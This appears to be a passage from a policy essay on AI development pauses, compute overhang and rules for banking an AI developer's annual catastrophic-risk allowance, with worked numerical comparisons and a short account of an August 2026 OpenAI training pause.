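In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a 12-month pause, a developer therefore has four times the computing power and does research twice as fast. His formula implies that the developer would then take about 11 months to make the progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause. Even if nobody learns anything about safety while waiting, as Gan assumes for this calculation, a pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the developer spends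 less time at the later, more dangerous levels.

The existing system remains in use during a pause. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because that system is already dangerous and using it for longer adds more risk than the faster finish removes.

This result depends on the assumption that each step is no more dangerous when the developer advances faster. By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, his scenario has a total hazard of 1.39, half of it step hazard, and after the pause the developer moves at least 35% faster at every stage than it would have without one. If the step hazard of each gain rose in proportion to speed, the faster pace would add at least 0.24 to the total, while the shorter time at dangerous levels would remove only 0.17. The pause would then make a catastrophe more likely.

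*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives a broader reason to doubt that slower is safer. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can reduce total risk by bringing solutions sooner and making society rich enough to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. However, in a passage quoted by 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), they write that running risky experiments earlier leaves total risk unchanged, but that faster progress raises the risk from experiments if the hazard grows more than proportionally with their rate.

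The dispute is therefore partly about a quantity nobody has measured. Those who worry about an overhang think ten advances in a month are more dangerous than ten in a year, because there is less time to test each system and react to problems. If they are right, the case for several small steps over one large jump is also stronger, because it depends on having time to notice warnings.

An overhang may also shorten a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the frozen frontier. After two years, it would need less than six because it would have more computing power by then, leaving the leading country less time to detect cheating and respond. In the paper's example, the agreement can last about 19 months before the monitoring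 needed to deter cheating stops being worthwhile. If both countries do matched safety research that each can verify, it lasts about 25 months.

A developer that slowed down for three years could stockpile chips, but without banking it would still face a 0.125% ceiling in year four. With full banking, it could use the chips and its saved allowance in the same year to rush ahead. If its estimates were right, the 1.175% would already include the danger of moving fast, but a developer with little experience of such speed would find that danger hard to estimate.

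OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows how delaying work differs from banking risk. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained and tested smaller ones to gather evidence that its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

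A set of safeguards allowed OpenAI to restart. It did not claim that the pause entitled it to take more risk afterwards, and a longer pause would not have justified a larger run. The pause also allowed little build-up of computing power, since two weeks of growth at Gan's assumed rate adds about 5%. Under an annual ceiling with full banking, however, the pause would also have added to OpenAI's saved risk allowance. If the year's planned activity carried a 0.5% risk, spread evenly, stopping all of it for two weeks would have banked about 0.02%.

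### What year four permits under each rule

The limits that other systems have placed on saving would restrict the jump by very different amounts. The table shows the most risk the developer may impose in one year if it has used 40% of its ceiling in each earlier year.

| Rule | Year three | Year four | Year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No banking | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.063% |
| Withdrawal limit: total risk at most twice the ceiling | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.125% |
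| Decay: the bank halves every year | 0.55% | 0.35% | 0.213% |
| Expiry after two years | 1.15% | 0.575% | 0.288% |
| Withdrawal penalty: saved allowance counts two for one | 0.7% | 0.65% | 0.625% |
| Full banking | 1.15% | 1.175% | 1.188% |

If there is a 10% chance that the estimates are ten times too low, the expected risk is 1.9 times each figure. Full banking would then permit an expected risk of 2.23% in year four, compared with 0.24% without banking.

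Suppose a developer stays far below its annual ceiling for three years, then wants to build a system with an estimated risk of 0.5% in year four. A ban on banking forbids this. Under the ban, the developer also cannot make up for a year in which chips were scarce or a project ran late.

A limit of twice the annual ceiling shrinks as the ceilings fall. The ceilings from year four onwards add up to 0.25%, so the developer can use at most 0.25% of what it has saved, and the other 0.8% can never be used. A developer that knew this would stop saving early. The limit would also forbid the careful version of the project, which takes four steps of 0.29% over four years. A fixed limit of 0.3% a year would allow that version, because the bank could cover the part of each step that exceeded that year's ceiling, but it would still forbid the 0.5% project in any single year.

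If saved allowance decays, as in the statisticians' rule for fading error allowances, the developer loses part of its savings each year it waits. The 0.6% it saved in year one shrinks to 0.3% in year two and 0.075% by year four. After three careful years it can add 0.225% to its fourth ceiling, which is too little for the 0.5% project. Decay most hurts a developer that wants to wait until it understands its next system better, and gives it a reason to use its savings soon after earning them.

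Expiry has the same effect, but more abruptly. The year-one savings don't lapse until the end of year three, so the developer can still jump by 1.15% that year, almost exactly as much as full banking would permit. The 0.575% limit in year four applies only to a developer that lets its largest saving lapse. Many owners of north-eastern power plants faced the same choice with their nitrogen oxide allowances and used up the old ones. Expiry could therefore bring the jump forward by a year and leave less time for testing beforehand.

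Under a simple version of the north-eastern states' rule, each unit of extra risk uses two units of saved allowance, and the developer has no deadline for using its savings. The 0.5% project is possible in year four, but it uses 0.75% of the bank instead of 0.375%. Saving always has some value, though only half as much as under full banking. A developer that needs an extra 0.05% to fix a delayed project faces the same two-for-one rate as one that wants a large capability jump. And 0.65% is still more than five times the year's ceiling.

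Full banking lets a developer keep all of its unused allowance and choose when to use it. The jump it permits grows every year that the developer waits, even as the ceilings fall towards zero. By year ten the ceiling is about 0.002%, but a developer that has used 40% of its allowance each year can still impose a risk of 1.2% in one year, more than 600 times as much. The falling ceilings are then a poor guide to the risk people may face in any particular year.

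None of these limits stops the developer from using its whole permitted amount on one training run in January. A regulator that wanted warnings could instead release the saved allowance in four equal parts, and have independent assessors study the system built with each part before releasing the next. If each review took three months, the developer would have to wait nine months before the final step. A rival without such a rule might overtake it in that time.
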